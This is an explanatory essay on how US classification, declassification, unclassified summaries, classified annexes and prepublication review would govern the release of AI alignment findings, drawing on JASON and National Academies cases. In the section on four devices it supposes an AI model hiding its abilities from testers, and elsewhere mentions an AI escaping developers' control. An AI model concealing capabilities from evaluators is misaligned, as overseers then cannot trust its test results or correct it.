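# Unclassified summaries, classified annexes and prepublication review for AI risk findings

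## How findings become secret and who may release them

Governments sometimes ask outside experts to judge a risk from secret evidence. In the United States, these experts hold security clearances, which permit them to see secret information, and they usually work in a group, such as a National Academies committee, a national commission, or JASON, a group of academic scientists who advise federal agencies. Such a group is a *cleared body*, and the agency that commissions and pays for its study is the *sponsor*. A *finding* is the group's conclusion about a risk, together with the evidence and method that support it. An *alignment finding* is about whether an AI system pursues the aims its developers or users intend and stays under their control.

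A *classification authority*, not the experts who reach a finding, decides whether the public may read it. This authority is the official or agency entitled to make information secret and to release it. Part of a secret finding can still become public in four ways, which all depend on the same rules: an unclassified summary, a public version of the full report with the secrets removed, a public report with a secret annex, or an agency's review of what people with security clearances write.

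### Levels, clearances and guides

American secrecy rules come mostly from presidential orders, and only in small part from statutes. *Security Classification Policy and Procedure* (Kosar, 2009) traces these orders back to one that Franklin D. Roosevelt issued in 1940. The current one is *Executive Order 13526* (White House, 2009), which Barack Obama signed that December.

Executive Order 13526 is still in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system, announced new appeal procedures in August 2026. In ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), the office's director wrote that the classification rules "are defined by Executive Order 13526". The office's list of notices, which runs to 4 November (ISOO, 2026), contains none announcing an amendment to the order in 2025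 or 2026.

The order sets three levels of secrecy, based on the harm an official expects from a leak. Information is Confidential if the official expects damage to national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect "exceptionally grave damage". At each level the official must be able to identify or describe the damage. If they have significant doubt about which level applies, they must choose the lower one, and if they have significant doubt about whether to classify the information at all, they must leave it unclassified.

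To read classified files, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need-to-know", which the White House defined as a determination within the executive branch that the person requires the specific information for an authorised government function. Some programmes add further restrictions. The government therefore controls which evidence the members of a cleared body see, and two members with identical clearances may not have read the same material.

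Original classification is the first decision that information is secret. Only the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates, and government officials with a written delegation may make it. Outside experts cannot, so a contractor or grantee who produces something new that seems to need protection has to guard it as though it were secret and send it to the agency with authority over the subject. The agency then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

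Derivative classification happens later, when someone quotes, paraphrases or summarises secret material in a new document and carries the old marking across. Nearly all classification decisions are derivative. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, an essay of September 2026, cites 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one. These figures are rough. ISOO stopped publishing government-wide counts after 2017's because the agencies' data were so poor.

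The people making those derivative decisions work from earlier documents or from a *classification guide*. A guide breaks a subject into elements and gives a classification level and duration for each element that must be secret. Report writers look up each point, mark the passage accordingly, and mark the remaining passages as unclassified. The Federation of American Scientists, a research group that follows secrecy policy, counted more than 2,000 such guides in use when Obama signed the order. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has since turned its guide into a searchable online portal for its staff, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). If neither a guide nor an earlier document covers a point, someone with original classification authority has to decide whether to classify it, which could happen often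 with new kinds of AI findings.

### What an agency may classify, and what it may not

An agency may classify information only if four conditions hold together:

- An official with original authority makes the decision.
- The government owns or controls the information, or somebody produced it by or for the government.
- The information falls into one of eight categories.
- The official expects its disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe how.

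The second condition matters for AI because a company that tests its own model with its own money and staff does not appear to produce anything the government can classify under the order. The same test done under a government contract would meet the condition.

Most of the eight categories cover traditional secrets: military plans, foreign government information, intelligence sources and methods, foreign relations, the protection of nuclear materials, and weapons of mass destruction. An alignment finding is most likely to fall under the two broadest categories, which cover "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security" and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, installations and infrastructure. An agency may also classify a compilation of unclassified facts if together they reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone and that itself meets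 the standard for classification. A finding that a cleared body assembles entirely from open papers could therefore become classified.

The order also prohibits officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of information that needs no protection. They may not classify basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security". Both rules predate the 2009 order and appear in nearly the same words in the White House's *Executive Order 12352 re Classifications of National Security Information* (1982).

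These prohibitions are hard to use, though on paper they protect a good share of what an alignment researcher would want to publish. The ban on hiding mistakes depends on the official's purpose, and an official who wants to hide an embarrassing result can nearly always also name some real damage that release would cause. The research exemption does not cover work clearly related to national security, and that relation is easy to argue for a capable AI system. The order also gives private persons no right they can enforce in court. Enforcement takes place inside the executive branch, where cleared insiders may challenge a marking, ISOO's director may require an agency to declassify what it has wrongly classified, and officials who knowingly misclassify information face discipline.

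Certain nuclear information is secret under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which makes it *Restricted Data* by statute rather than by an official's decision under the order. The White House left its handling and release to that Act. This could matter for an AI finding if, for example, the evidence included a model's answers to questions about warhead design, because a release under the order would not cover Restricted Data.

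### Who may release a secret

Ordinarily, the official who classified the information may declassify it, as may that official's successor or supervisor, or anyone to whom the agency has delegated the power in writing. Classification also expires, but usually too late to be of much use to someone deciding this year whether to trust an AI system. The classifier sets an expiry date, which is ten years away by default and in most cases no more than 25. Records of permanent historical value are declassified automatically after 25 years unless an exemption applies.

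Several people can override the originating agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) lists the main ones. The President may declassify documents from any part of the executive branch. The Director of National Intelligence may declassify intelligence after consulting the head of the agency it came from. *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in July 2026 President Trump said Pulte, then the acting director, could release whatever he chose. The order does not give the director that freedom, though a president could approve each release himself.

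The intelligence committee of either chamber of Congress can vote to disclose secret information in the public interest. The President then has five days to object in writing, and if he does, the question can go to the full chamber. Congress can also pass a law directing a review, as it did for records of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

This list does not include cleared bodies themselves. The 9/11 Commission wanted the public to see its roughly 7,000-word summary of the President's intelligence briefings on al-Qaeda and 17 interview transcripts. The Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the President on such releases, was still urging the release of both in its May 2026 report, more than two decades after the commission finished.

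### What the two Acts require

Under the Freedom of Information Act, people can request records from any executive branch agency and sue if it refuses. The Act exempts "properly classified" information. A requester can argue that a document no longer meets the standards for classification, but the Congressional Research Service considers the Act of limited use for obtaining classified information. If a document's existence is secret, the agency may decline to say whether it has the document. An agency may also classify a document after receiving a request for it, but the agency's head, deputy head or a designated senior official must take part in or direct the decision, and each document must be considered separately.

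A second kind of request, mandatory declassification review, requires an agency to re-examine a specific document, and the requester can appeal to an interagency panel. It does not cover information that originates with commissions the sitting President has appointed. Like the Freedom of Information Act, it cannot force the release of properly classified information, as the Federation of American Scientists' *On Declassification of "Properly Classified" Information* (2016) explains. The order's only provision for releasing such information is a clause that lets an agency head decide, "in some exceptional cases", that the public interest outweighs the damage. The Federation complains that outsiders have no formal way to request that decision. The complaint looks sound, because the order's text on mandatory reviews obliges an agency to declassify only what no longer meets the classification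 standards, although the Congressional Research Service discusses the clause as part of mandatory review.

The *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1972) appears more demanding. A committee of outsiders that advises the President or an agency must file a charter, announce its meetings, open them to the public and keep detailed minutes. It must make its reports and working papers available for inspection and file copies of each report with the Library of Congress. These duties to make papers available and file copies are subject to the Freedom of Information Act, so secret reports stay secret. An agency may close a meeting that deals with classified matter if it gives its reasons in writing, and the committee must then give the public a summary of its activities at least once a year. Committees advising the Central Intelligence Agency are exempt, and those of the National Academy of Sciences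 have their own provision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2016), privately contracted committees were also outside the Act.

### Unclassified does not mean public

*Controlled unclassified information* is not classified, but rules still keep it from general release. For years each agency had its own labels for it, such as "Official Use Only". In Executive Order 13556 (Federal Register, 2010), Obama called this an "inefficient, confusing patchwork" and replaced it with a single government-wide programme. That order is also in force. In March 2026 ISOO (2026) cited both orders when it barred agency staff from entering classified or controlled unclassified information into AI systems that lack approval to hold it.

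In 2003 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear weapons, considered using such a label to withhold an entire report. The 35-page report came from a 15-member committee of outside experts, which the agency had dissolved by email that June. According to Government Executive's *Energy Department might not release disbanded committee’s report*, an official said the agency might release the full text, release a sanitised version, or withhold the report as "Official Use Only". The agency's defence programmes office favoured withholding it, arguing that its contents were "dated" and "sensitive", neither of which is a ground for classification.

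Members disagreed about how important the report was. Ellen Williams, a physicist, doubted that it held anything "terribly earthshaking". Raymond Jeanloz thought it might challenge the administration's case for shortening the time needed to prepare a nuclear test and for work on new warhead concepts. He attributed the delay more to confusion than to suppression. Sidney Drell, another physicist, said he did not know which was the cause.

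Representative Edward Markey argued that the Advisory Committee Act obliged the agency to release the report where possible and to send copies to the Library of Congress. The duty to file copies was stronger ground than the Act's duty to keep papers open for inspection. The inspection duty lasts only "until the advisory committee ceases to exist", and NNSA had just abolished the committee, but the filing duty has no such limit. Government Executive's account ends before the agency's lawyers had finished their review, so the case is evidence of what an agency could threaten to do with an unclassified report, but not of what NNSA finally did.

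An agency today would have somewhat less discretion. Under guidance that ISOO (2026) issued in September, controls must rest on a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy, so an official's view that a report is "sensitive" is not enough. Each controlled item needs a date or event that ends the controls, and agencies must have a process for hearing challenges. A sponsor can still withhold a report that contains no classified information if a law, regulation or government-wide policy covers it.

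### Four devices

Suppose a cleared body concludes that an AI model hid some of its abilities from its testers. Part of the evidence is an intercepted message from a foreign laboratory, but the main experiments involve nothing secret.

An *unclassified summary* gives the public a short statement of the report's conclusions while the report itself stays classified. Readers would learn that the body thinks the model hid its abilities, but perhaps little about the body's reasons for thinking so. Whoever writes the summary has to leave out everything marked classified, including any conclusion that would reveal the intercept.

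An *abbreviated public version* is a copy of the classified report with the protected material removed. It would keep the experiments and most of the argument but omit the passages on the intercept. Agencies must already mark which portions of a classified document are secret, so editors can start from those markings, though a paragraph that is harmless on its own can be revealing in context.

A *classified annex* is a secret supplement to a report whose main text is public. In this example, the authors write the main text for the public from the start and put the intercept in the annex. The White House told officials to use such an addendum "whenever practicable" when the secret part of a document is small, or else to prepare a version that is unclassified or classified at the lowest possible level. An annex suits this example because the experiments support the finding without the intercept.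 It would be much less suitable if the finding rested on the intercept.

*Prepublication review* is an agency's check of what a current or former clearance holder writes, before that person may publish it. It applies to people, whereas the other three apply to a report. A member of the body who wanted to describe the experiments in a journal article a year later might have to submit the draft, even if the sponsor had already released a summary. (An agency's check of an institution's report for protected information before release is a *security review*.) If a nondisclosure agreement requires the author to submit the draft, the author cannot use the order's procedures for challenging a classification or requesting a mandatory review of that draft.

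## Unclassified summaries and the practice of JASON

Someone who reads only an unclassified summary has to take its conclusion largely on trust. JASON has written several of these summaries, mostly on nuclear weapons, and a few concerned major decisions. Sometimes the conclusion was all that readers needed, but at other times people argued about the part they could not see.

### What JASON is and who pays for it

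About 20 physicists set up JASON, named after the figure in Greek myth, in January 1960 to advise the government after the Soviet launch of Sputnik. Finkbeiner (2011) reports in *JASON past, present, and future* that its members all hold top-secret clearances and meet for six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, to answer questions from five to ten government sponsors. The questions must be specific and answerable, and the answers address technical matters, not policy. Members think they are most useful on classified science, because it cannot go out for ordinary peer review and the small, closed groups of government scientists who do it can lose touch with reality.

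JASON's sponsors have included NNSA, the Central Intelligence Agency, the National Reconnaissance Office (which runs spy satellites), the Census Bureau and the Department of Health and Human Services, according to the Federation of American Scientists. JASON picks its own members, whereas officials choose the members of many other advisory panels. In 2002 it gave up its contract with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency rather than accept three people the agency wanted to add. Another Pentagon office took over the contract and tried to end it in 2019. The office said this made "economic sense", but *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, an article from the government watchdog POGO, points out that JASON cost only about $7 million a year.

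NNSA kept the group going for the rest of that year. Section 222 of the next defence authorisation act, U.S. Congress' *Advisory Role of JASON Scientific Advisory Group* (2019), then required the Secretary of Defense to seek JASON's advice on an ongoing basis, including on ways to defeat "existential and technologically-amplified threats to national security". That wording could cover an AI system that escapes its developers' control. The Secretary must also give the defence committees in Congress 180 days' notice before ending the arrangement.

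JASON was still active in May 2026, with about 70 members, according to a Defense Department notice in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*. The department was looking for a research centre to take over the group's administration from the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit company whose contract was due to expire on 27 August. But an order under that contract, worth up to $7.0 million, pays for support until 28 February 2027, according to HigherGov (2026).

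### How a study becomes a public document

A study begins when JASON and a sponsor agree on a question and the sponsor agrees to pay. Publication is easiest to arrange at this point. The National Science Foundation did so in 2019, when it commissioned an unclassified report on research security for wide circulation.

The members then do the work and write the report. MITRE's staff manage the clearances, maintain the secure rooms, control the classified documents and help with report writing, according to Govly's *JASON Advisory Group Program Management, Logistics, and Security Support Services* (2026). JASON's writers carry over the markings from their classified sources. If a new point seems to need protection, they refer it to an agency with classification authority.

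JASON writes separate, unclassified executive summaries for some of its classified reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*, an index of the group's public work, includes summaries from 2007, 2009 and 2015, each with its own report number ending in "E". The index has only an abstract for a 2014 study of Arctic radar, and only an introduction for a 1999 study of the performance margins of nuclear warheads.

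The sponsor decides whether to release the result, even when it is unclassified. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) is an executive summary about *pits*, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, dated 25 March and with "Unclassified" in its title. The cover restricts distribution to NNSA and its contractors, gives "Critical Technology" as the reason, and refers everyone else to NNSA. The restriction is dated 29 January, which suggests that it was settled about two months before JASON finished the summary.

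The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, obtained a copy from NNSA in which the agency had blacked out the whole text. The group pointed out in *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* that JASON's two earlier analyses of the subject had both come with public summaries. In place of JASON's findings, NNSA had written "(b) (5)", the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for an agency's internal advice and deliberations, which is separate from the exemption for classified information.

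NNSA had provided a blacked-out copy of the summary on 15 July. It released the full text on 7 August, according to the Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*. (On 20 August, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) dated the release to the previous week, but the Los Alamos Study Group's *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports and Plutonium Pit Aging Documents* (2026), last updated on 7 August, already lists the summary.) NNSA could reverse itself in about three weeks because it had nothing to declassify. It continued to withhold the full report, which Congress had commissioned.

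Other sponsors have been just as reluctant to release JASON reports. The Federation of American Scientists reported in 2019 that the Agriculture Department had refused a request for an unclassified report on the same grounds of internal deliberation. The text later became public. The National Reconnaissance Office went further and classified a 2018 study of satellite performance after someone requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. Until then, the study had been unclassified but labeled for official use only.

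If a sponsor refuses to release a report, JASON can do little. Its members have the right to challenge a classification, but that does not help when the text is already unclassified, as the plutonium summary was. Section 222 gives the group no right to publish, but it requires the Pentagon to send the defence committees a yearly summary of JASON's studies under the arrangement, so Congress should at least know which reports to ask for. JASON can decline a study if it dislikes the terms, and it can choose its own question, as it did in 2020 when it examined how universities could reopen their laboratories during the COVID-19 pandemic.

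Requests from outsiders led to several of the contested releases. Even an order from Congress for a report does not guarantee its publication. In 2016, at Congress's direction, JASON wrote a letter report on underground plutonium experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. NNSA released a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

### How much of JASON's work is public

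Accounts of how many of JASON's reports are unclassified differ, even within the Federation of American Scientists. Its index gives the unclassified share as "approximately half", but in a 2020 article the Federation wrote that the majority were "classified or otherwise restricted from public release". Aftergood (2006), in *The Secret History of the JASONs*, called the publications "mostly classified", and Finkbeiner put the classified share at between half and three-quarters.

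These figures partly measure different things. A report can be unclassified but unavailable, as the plutonium summary was until August 2026, so half of the reports could be unclassified while most remained unavailable. The share may also have changed over time, as JASON took on more work for civilian agencies such as the Census Bureau.

POGO reported in 2019 that JASON produced about 12 to 15 reports a year, which would make roughly 48 to 60 over four years. The Federation's index contains 14 public reports dated from 2017 to 2020, two of them redacted, or at most about 29 percent of the total. The Federation describes its index as a selection, so the true share could be higher, but at least 24 reports would have to be public for it to reach half.

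JASON reports are also released unevenly. In *Moletronics, Insonification, and More from JASON*, the Federation of American Scientists complained that agencies had approved no new JASON reports for release since October 2009, whereas seven of the 14 recent ones date from 2020. Several of those seven were for civilian sponsors or on civilian subjects, including astronomy and the census. The public record therefore poorly reflects JASON's work for the military and the intelligence agencies.

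### Vietnam and the test ban

In the spring of 1966 Freeman Dyson, a physicist and JASON member, heard a senior Pentagon official suggest that the United States might drop an occasional nuclear weapon in Vietnam to keep the enemy guessing. Dyson and three colleagues were appalled and decided to study the idea properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*. POGO attributes the remark to a high-ranking military officer.

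The result was a top-secret report of about 55 pages, *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*. Dyson, Gomer and colleagues examined what American nuclear strikes would achieve and what would happen if the other side obtained such weapons and used them on American forces. They worked through two possible targets for such an attack, a helicopter park at An Khe and the harbour at Da Nang. They concluded that using the weapons "would offer the U.S. no military advantage commensurate with its political cost", a line Kucia quoted in *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam* when the report became public. They thought the political effects would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic".

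Kucia and the Los Angeles Times date the report to 1966, when work on it began, but the citation in the Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* gives March 1967. Nautilus, a research group, had asked the Pentagon for the report and waited 19 years for an answer. Its page dates the release to 4 December 2003, which must be a mistake, since newspapers were already discussing the text in March of that year. POGO says the Pentagon declassified it in 2002, so the release was probably on 4 December 2002, more than 35 years after the report was written.

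The report seems to have had an effect long before then. Seymour Deitchman, who spent 28 years at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which then housed JASON, said in 2003 that to his personal knowledge talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam stopped after the report. Gordon MacDonald, another of the institute's executives, recalled in 1998 that it had strongly affected President Johnson and Defence Secretary Robert McNamara. Both men were recalling events from three decades earlier and had reason to think well of JASON. But if they are right, the report worked without any public text, because the few officials who could have ordered a nuclear strike were able to read the whole argument.

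Secrecy was harder on the authors. The title and their names became known soon after the report first circulated, and some people took this as a sign that JASON was helping to plan a nuclear war. One of the four wrote for the Nautilus Institute that he could not explain the report's contents while it remained classified. A one-sentence summary would have corrected that impression, but it would not have helped anyone judge how fair the study was, which was a reasonable question. Steven Weinberg, one of the authors, later admitted that the conclusions were "pretty much what we expected from the beginning". Readers of the full text can take that into account and check whether the military analysis is sound anyway.

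JASON published *Nuclear Testing: Summary and Conclusions* in August 1995, when the Clinton administration was negotiating a treaty to ban nuclear tests and had to decide whether to keep the right to conduct very small ones. JASON had studied each type of weapon that would remain in the American stockpile to assess whether underground tests at various explosive yields would add much to confidence in them. On 11 August President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small, known as a *zero-yield* ban.

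Finkbeiner writes that JASON's judgement that the weapons could be considered reliable without tests allowed the administration to sign the treaty. The timing fits her account, but it doesn't show that the published summary changed anyone's mind, since the officials who made the decision could read the classified report. The summary was useful for explaining the decision to everyone else.

A bare conclusion served that purpose well because the public question was close to a yes-or-no one, and the conclusion answered it. The directors of the nuclear weapons laboratories, who were best placed to contradict JASON, also did not do so at that point. They had their own data and strong professional reasons to want more tests, yet Clinton cited their assurances when he announced his decision. For a reader without a clearance, their agreement was better evidence than a longer summary would have been.

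### How long warheads last

Plutonium is radioactive, and its decay slowly damages the metal. If pits wear out, the government has to make new ones, which is very expensive. JASON reviewed the laboratories' work on the question in 2006 and found that most pits had "credible lifetimes of at least 100 years". The Federation of American Scientists reported the unclassified summary that December and thought it weakened the case for developing new weapons. (The Federation's index dates the document itself 11 January 2007, so the public copy there may be a slightly later edition.)

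The finding was useful even to people who couldn't check it, because the margin was so large. Even if JASON's estimate had been too high by a decade or two, most pits would still not have needed replacing at once. Finkbeiner says that a JASON study helped to defeat the Bush administration's plan for a new bomb, the Reliable Replacement Warhead. She does not say which study, and the pit summary was probably not the only JASON work that contributed, since JASON reviewed the new warhead's design separately in 2007.

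The same sentence is much less useful for planning a factory, because "most" leaves some pits out and a planner needs to know which ones, how many and how soon they might fail. Without the data and the method, a reader also can't work out how a new measurement changes the estimate, and must wait for JASON to produce another. JASON did so in a letter report of November 2019, which reached Congress the following April, and again in 2026. Meanwhile, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, NNSA often cited ageing plutonium as a reason for its multi-billion-dollar programme to make new pits. The group argued in 2025 that the evidence did not support this.

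The 2026 summary has not ended the argument. JASON found that the pits were ageing slowly. It also urged NNSA to speed up construction of Scorpius, a machine for X-raying plutonium experiments, and expected the agency to be on track by 2030 to better understand how ageing affects a pit's performance. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which opposes the new pits, took the key finding to be that ageing was not affecting existing weapons, in its press release *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study*. Supporters of the new pits could point out that JASON still wanted more experiments. The two readings are compatible, and the remaining dispute is about how much spending the uncertainty justifies. The full report might help settle it.

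JASON had already faced a sharper challenge over its September 2009 summary on *life extension programmes*, in which the laboratories refurbish old warheads and replace some of their parts instead of designing new ones. NNSA had asked whether the accumulated changes from ageing and refurbishment had become a problem. JASON answered that methods similar to those already used could keep the existing warheads in service for decades with no expected loss of confidence. Many readers took this to mean that the country did not need a new generation of warheads.

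The weapons laboratories disputed that reading. They were well placed to judge, because they maintained the warheads and knew the secret details, but they also had an interest in the answer, since new designs would bring them work. A member of the public could not tell how much weight to give either fact. The disagreement might have been about the condition of particular warheads, how broadly to read "similar methods", or how much confidence is enough. The evidence for deciding among these was in the classified report, which JASON's members could not quote in reply. The missing evidence had mattered less in 1995 because the laboratories agreed with the findings. Without that agreement in 2009, the public had only the summary's expert opinion against that of the laboratories.

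An AI finding could easily end up in the same position. If a cleared body announced that a model was safe to deploy and the company's own engineers disagreed, outsiders could not tell from a summary who was right. The finding would also go out of date much faster than one about plutonium, because developers replace their models within months.

### The sounds in Havana

From late 2016, American diplomats in Cuba reported strange sounds and various medical symptoms. Some suspected a microwave weapon. The State Department asked JASON to investigate, and in November 2018 the group delivered *Acoustic Signals and Physiological Effects on U.S. Diplomats in Cuba*. The report attributed the sounds to insects, most likely crickets, and not to a microwave weapon.

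The State Department did not publish a summary. The public first saw the report in 2021, with parts blacked out, after BuzzFeed News obtained it through an information request. For nearly three years, people trying to explain the sounds, including some who had heard them, did not know that a scientific group with access to secret evidence had offered an ordinary explanation.

Meanwhile, a National Academies committee studied the same cases and reported in December 2020 that directed, pulsed radio-frequency energy, a category that includes microwaves, was the most plausible explanation for some of the symptoms. Unless the State Department had privately given it a copy, the committee worked without JASON's analysis. Crickets could explain a sound without explaining an illness, so the two conclusions do not directly contradict each other. But had JASON's analysis been public, the committee would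 have had good reason to address it, and readers could have compared the two.

A one-line summary in 2018 would have told the public about the crickets, but it probably would have convinced few of the people who were ill. They would have wanted to know which recordings JASON had analysed, how closely these matched the insects, and how many of the incidents had no recording. Readers can look for those answers in the redacted report. JASON examined the incidents again in a report dated October 2021, and again found no compelling evidence that anyone had used a directed-energy weapon. That report reached the public through the New York Times.

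### An open report on AI

JASON's main public study of AI, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD*, dated January 2017, needed no summary because it is unclassified and has been available in full for years. *Artificial general intelligence* means a system that can handle as wide a range of intellectual tasks as a person can. The study was written for the Pentagon, which regarded AI as central to keeping its lead over rival powers, so a subject's military importance does not by itself rule out an open report.

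JASON was sceptical about artificial general intelligence, which it thought received attention out of proportion to its progress. Like many judgements from that time, this one has aged badly. JASON was writing several months before researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Because the whole argument is public, readers can check which claims depended on the systems of 2016 and which still apply. If only the conclusion were public, they could not tell whether JASON's reasons still held.

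## Paired reports and the National Academies' duty to publish

JASON has no right to publish its reports, but federal law requires the National Academies to publish the advice they give agencies. The Academies are private, non-profit institutions that advise the government under an 1863 congressional charter, through committees of unpaid outside experts. If a committee's report contains secrets, the institution must publish an abbreviated version to pair with the classified original.

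Two disputes over reports on terrorism show how well this duty works. In both, the public received almost everything the committee had wanted to publish, but it took about nine months in the first case and five years in the second.

### Why Congress wrote the rule

Until 1997 the Academy (as Congress and its auditors call the whole group of institutions) did not believe that the Federal Advisory Committee Act covered its committees. Early that year a federal appeals court ruled that the Act did cover them, in a case the Animal Legal Defense Fund had brought over a committee working for the Department of Health and Human Services. The Academy asked Congress to change the law, for reasons described in *Federal Research* (1998), a study by Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

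The Academy objected most to losing control of its committees. Under the Act, a federal official must chair or attend every meeting and may adjourn it, and Academy officials feared that sponsors would use this position to get drafts changed. They also thought that members would speak less freely in public. GAO asked 12 current and former committee members, selected by the Academy, about this. Two said they would serve on a committee that deliberated in public, three said they probably would not, and six said it would depend on the topic. Officials also worried about the paperwork, because each committee would have needed a charter from its sponsor, which they expected to take six to 12 months.

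The House passed the *Federal Advisory Committee Act Amendments of 1997* on 9 November, the Senate passed them four days later, and President Clinton signed them on 17 December. The amendments removed Academy committees from the Act's definition of an advisory committee and placed them under a new section 15, with lighter duties. Congress renumbered the section as 5 U.S.C. 1014 in December 2022, and its current clause on abbreviated reports is almost word for word the one from 1997.

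Secret reports were a small part of what the new section had to cover. Of the 1,331 reports the Academy issued between January 1993 and June 1997, only 79 were about defence and space, and many of those were presumably unclassified.

GAO's 1998 review was mostly about meetings and the Academy's new website. It covered 353 meetings from section 15's first six months. The Academy had closed at least part of 300 of them, most often so that members could draft reports, and it had closed seven data-gathering sessions under a Freedom of Information Act exemption. It had posted summaries for 90 percent of the closed sessions, after 13.5 days on average, though one set took 124 days. The Academy replied that none of this violated section 15, and GAO agreed because the section sets no time frame for posting summaries. GAO did not examine any abbreviated reports, for which the lack of a time frame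 would matter much more.

### What section 15 requires

The section bars an agency from using advice from an Academy committee that worked under an agreement with the agency unless the committee was free of government control and the Academy met several disclosure and comment requirements. The Academy must announce the members' names and let the public comment on them, open its data-gathering meetings to the public, publish brief summaries of its closed meetings, and name the outside reviewers of the draft. It must also publish the final report or, if the report contains exempt matter, "an abbreviated version of the report that does not disclose those matters".

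Exempt matter is anything the Freedom of Information Act exempts from disclosure. The exemptions cover proprietary and personal information as well as classified information, so the Academy may have to abbreviate a report that contains no government secrets. This could easily happen to a report on AI if a company gave the committee confidential test results.

Congress let the Academy decide what is exempt. The words "the Academy determines" appear in the clause on reports and the clauses on meetings, none of which gives the sponsor a role. But the Academy can hardly decide alone whether information is classified, since a classification authority has already decided what is secret. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2004) confirmed to the Academy in a letter of 4 February that a session planned for nine days later would expose committee members to classified information, as the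 exemption defines it. The Academy still had to formally determine that it could close the session, but it relied on the agency's confirmation to do so.

In theory, the Academy could conclude that an agency had classified material improperly, that the exemption therefore did not apply, and that it could publish. But its staff and committee members would be releasing material the government had marked as classified, and they could lose their clearances or face prosecution. The Academy would also be challenging its main customer, the federal government, which supplied about $145 million, or 85 percent, of its funding in fiscal year 1997.

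Congress did not define "abbreviated". The natural reading is that the Academy should remove only the exempt matter, because the clause calls for a version of the report, which suggests more than a summary. But a two-page statement of conclusions would also be shorter than the report and contain no exempt matter. The section does not require the Academy to keep every finding, the committee's level of confidence or a member's dissent, or to mark where it made cuts.

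Congress also set no deadline for the report, not even the "as soon as practicable" requirement that applies to summaries of closed meetings.

The penalty also falls on the wrong agencies. An agency cannot use a committee's advice until the public version is published, which gives it a reason to support publication only if it wants to follow the advice. An agency that dislikes the advice loses nothing by delaying the public version. Congress did not specify who should enforce the bar on use, or what happens if an agency classifies an entire report. In that case, the Academy would have to publish a version that discloses nothing in the original, so it would have nothing to publish unless the agency changed its mind.

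### Spent nuclear fuel

Operators of nuclear reactors have to keep used fuel in pools of water for about five years, until it is cool enough to seal in casks of steel and concrete. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a group of independent scientists argued in a journal that an attacker could drain a pool and start a fire "significantly worse than Chernobyl". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission maintained that pools and casks were equally safe. Congress asked the Academy to examine the question and produce a classified report within six months, along with an unclassified summary for the general public, according to the National Academies' *Summary for Congress*. The Academy therefore had a direct request from Congress to publish, in addition to its duty under section 15.

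The committee delivered the classified report in July 2004. Talks with the Commission about the public text began in August. On 12 November the Academy asked the Commission to review a draft, according to the title of a docket entry (Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NAS Document* (2004)). The two sides took another four and a half months to agree on the text.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2005) told Congress in a letter that it had found the proposed texts "inappropriate for public release". *Agencies Fight Over Report on Sensitive Atomic Wastes* (Wald, 2005) reports that a Commission official described the problem as "aggregation". The draft contained no secret facts, but a reader could combine the facts it did contain into something useful. The compilation rule in today's classification order rests on similar reasoning. The worry is sensible for a report on weak points, since an attacker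 gains from having them all in one place. It is also very hard to answer, because an agency that relies on it doesn't have to identify any single dangerous sentence.

The committee agreed that information useful to terrorists should stay secret. But it thought the Commission could safely tell the public about the general kinds of threat it was considering, and could tell plant operators about specific vulnerabilities without explaining how to exploit them. It made this argument in the public version of *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006), a report by the National Research Council, the Academies' operating arm. The committee also complained that some information was difficult or impossible to get, including the *design basis threat*, the attack a plant must be able to withstand. The Commission denied withholding information from the committee, according to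 IEEE Spectrum's *Perils of Plutonium*. Three commissioners had met the committee on 24 January 2005, and the Commission told Congress that its staff then supplied further classified and sensitive material.

The dispute became public in March, on unequal terms. The Academy took the unusual step of sending members of Congress its own version of the report, without the classified information but with some material it called "safety sensitive". A few days later, on 14 March, the Commission's chairman, Nils Diaz, sent lawmakers an unclassified rebuttal of the classified report. He wrote that the committee had used some unreasonable scenarios and that some of its recommendations "lacked a sound technical basis", and gave as an example a finding that it would be prudent to move fuel into dry casks earlier. William Colglazier, the Academy's executive officer, called this account of the report incomplete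 and inaccurate. Two reviewers and one of the authors agreed with him, but all three told Wald they could not discuss the contents because the report was still classified.

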